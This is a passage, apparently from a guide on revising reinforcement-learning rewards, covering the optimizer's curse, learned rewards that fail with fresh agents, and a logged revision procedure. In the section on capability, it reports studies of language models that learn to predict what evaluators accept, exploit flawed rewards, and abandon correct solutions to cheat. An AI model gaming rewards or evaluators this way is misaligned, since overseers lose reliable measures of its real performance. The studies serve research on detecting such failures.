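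The winner's score becomes the standard for the next round of revision. If the average success rate is 50% and one standard deviation is 10 percentage points, the winner appears to succeed 82% of the time but actually succeeds 66%. A revision that raises the true rate to 70% may look worse, and the designer may undo it.

As a remedy, *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) proposes moving each estimate towards what one expected beforehand, and moving it further when the measurement is noisier. This can change which option ranks first. Suppose earlier rewards succeeded about half the time, and one new reward succeeds in 9 of 10 runs and another in 82 of 100. Adding ten imaginary runs, five of them successful, to each record lowers the first reward to 14 of 20, or 70%, and the second to 87 of 110, or 79%.

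A simpler option for a lay designer is to test the winning reward again on new runs. Booth and colleagues did this with a reward that stood out because it scored 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. In 30 new trials, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The difference was real, but only about half as large as it first appeared.

### Rewards that fail with a fresh agent

An agent can perform well even if its latest reward is poor, because it may have learned part of its behaviour from earlier versions of the reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023) studied systems that learn a reward from preferences while training an agent on it. After each run, they froze the reward and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent often did much worse than the original.

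With a simulated running robot, more training between rounds of comparison produced better original agents but worse new ones. The researchers suspect that the comparisons were too similar. A well-trained agent mostly produces good runs, so the reward was learned from few examples of the bad runs that a new agent starts with.

The same researchers also built a small two-room world where the agent should stay in the inner room. The original agents rarely visited the outer room, so the learned reward there was largely arbitrary and sometimes higher than anywhere in the inner room. Some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and scored close to zero. Averaging five separately learned rewards removed these failures, because the five rarely had the same errors. The preferences came from a computer and the tasks were simple, so the size of the effect could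 be quite different with people.

The same problem can affect hand-written rewards. Some systems, including Reward Design Agent, start each new agent from the best earlier one to save time. Suppose a robot learns to stand in the first round, and in the third round the designer deletes the reward for standing because removing it makes no difference. That robot still stands, but one trained from scratch on the final reward may never learn to. The designer should therefore keep some bad runs among the comparisons and train at least one agent from scratch before accepting a reward.

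### When the agent becomes more capable

A reward that works with one learner may fail with a more capable one. In 2022, Pan and colleagues found five cases where true performance fell as they enlarged the networks. In four of them, including the car that stopped on the ramp, the fall was sudden and hard to predict from the trend among smaller networks. In most cases the faulty reward and the true one were strongly correlated, so a good match in early tests offers limited protection.

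In another traffic test, the agent was made more capable by giving it finer control over its acceleration instead of increasing its size. Its score on the faulty reward stayed about the same, but its true performance fell. A designer may therefore run into the same problem after replacing a sensor or motor, even without changing the reward or the algorithm.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that language models trained on flawed rewards improved in three abilities before sustained reward hacking began. They first got better at judging whether their own solutions were correct, then at predicting what the evaluator would accept, and then at reasoning about how to exploit it. A designer who monitors these abilities might catch the problem earlier than one who watches only the models' behaviour.

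A capable model may find the flaw without any training on the task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted simple grid tasks for language models and found that leading models earned high visible rewards while doing poorly on safety aims hidden from them. Earlier training can also contribute. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), most ordinary models had no strong tendency to exploit a flawed reward and still benefited from training on it. Models first trained on examples that included cheating were more likely to exploit it, and they started sooner when a larger share of those examples contained cheating. Some began cheating when their true performance stopped improving, and others gave up correct solutions to cheat.

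A new model or a larger network is therefore a reason to repeat all the tests, even if the reward hasn't changed.

### A procedure for revising a reward

No study has tested a complete revision procedure on lay designers, but the failures above suggest what such a procedure should include. Before the first revision, the designer would write down the aims, list unacceptable results, set aside some test cases and decide when to stop. These steps are much easier to do honestly before the designer has seen an agent that almost works.

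The designer then keeps a log. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose living documents that record what a system optimises, the assumptions behind that choice and every later change. They want designers to state what they expect and what evidence would count against it. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) describes six sections for such a report, including one on performance measures and possible failures and one with a log of changes. These reports are meant for organisations that run AI systems, and most of the sections would be too much for one person revising a reward. An entry for the Hungry Thirsty example could be as short as this:

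| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Failure | With food and water in opposite corners, the agent never leaves the water |
| Suspected cause | It earns points for being hungry but not thirsty |
| Change | Lower that reward from 0.3 to 0 |
| Expected result | The agent eats in every layout |
| Result | It still stays at the water when the food is far away |
| Decision | Undo the change and reward only steps without hunger |

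Writing down the expected result first makes it harder to explain a failure away. The log also lets the designer return to an earlier reward and check whether the same complaint recurs.

Each log entry should contain one change, because otherwise nobody can tell which change caused the result. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows how hard this is to keep up when searching for a better design method. The researchers logged 24 versions of their method, most of which differed from an earlier one in a single choice. A version near the end beat the starting point by only 0.01. The final version beat it by 0.21, but in one step the researchers had changed which version of each agent to keep, stopped cutting training short and increased the number of training runs. Their separate tests suggest that changing which version to keep helped, but the log can't show how much. When two changes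 make sense only together, the designer can treat them as one and say so in the log.

The test cases set aside at the start should differ in ways that matter, such as the distance between food and water, and the designer shouldn't look at them while tuning. The same researchers developed their method on four tasks, then checked that it still ranked near the top on tasks they hadn't used. This check protects well against luck, since the best of 24 versions probably looked better than it was.

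Next, someone should train a new agent from scratch on the reward under a second learning setup. A bad result there doesn't always mean that the reward is bad. In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) found that the best settings for an algorithm often depend on the reward, and the best reward often depends on the settings. The second setup should therefore be able to learn the task from some other reasonable reward, or every reward will appear to fail. Software could run this test automatically, since a lay designer can't be expected to choose an algorithm. If the reward works in only one setup, it helps to follow Booth and colleagues' advice and keep one reward that defines the task and a separate one that helps a particular algorithm learn it.

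Every few rounds, the designer should compare the current reward with the original list of aims and ask what each term is for. Terms added to fix one agent's fault may no longer have a purpose, and a reward for something like drinking may have turned a means into an end. If the aims themselves have changed, the designer has good reason to revise the list but should record the change in the log, and earlier comparisons may no longer apply.

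Designers need a rule for stopping because repeated testing will eventually produce a good result by chance. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 80% and the designer wants at least 19 successes in 20 runs. The agent has about a 7% chance of passing one test. If the designer keeps making changes that have no effect and stops at the first pass, the chance of passing within ten rounds is 51%.

The rule also has to allow for noise in the measurements. With 50 runs per agent and success rates near 80%, chance alone typically changes the difference between two agents by about 8 percentage points, so waiting for gains to fall below 2 points would mean reacting to noise. A workable rule might be to stop tuning after two consecutive rounds without a gain larger than the noise, or after ten rounds, whichever comes first. The designer would then accept the reward only if a new agent meets every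 essential requirement on the test cases set aside at the start. If it doesn't, the designer should reconsider the outcome measures or ask a specialist to look at the learning setup, and set aside new test cases before starting again.
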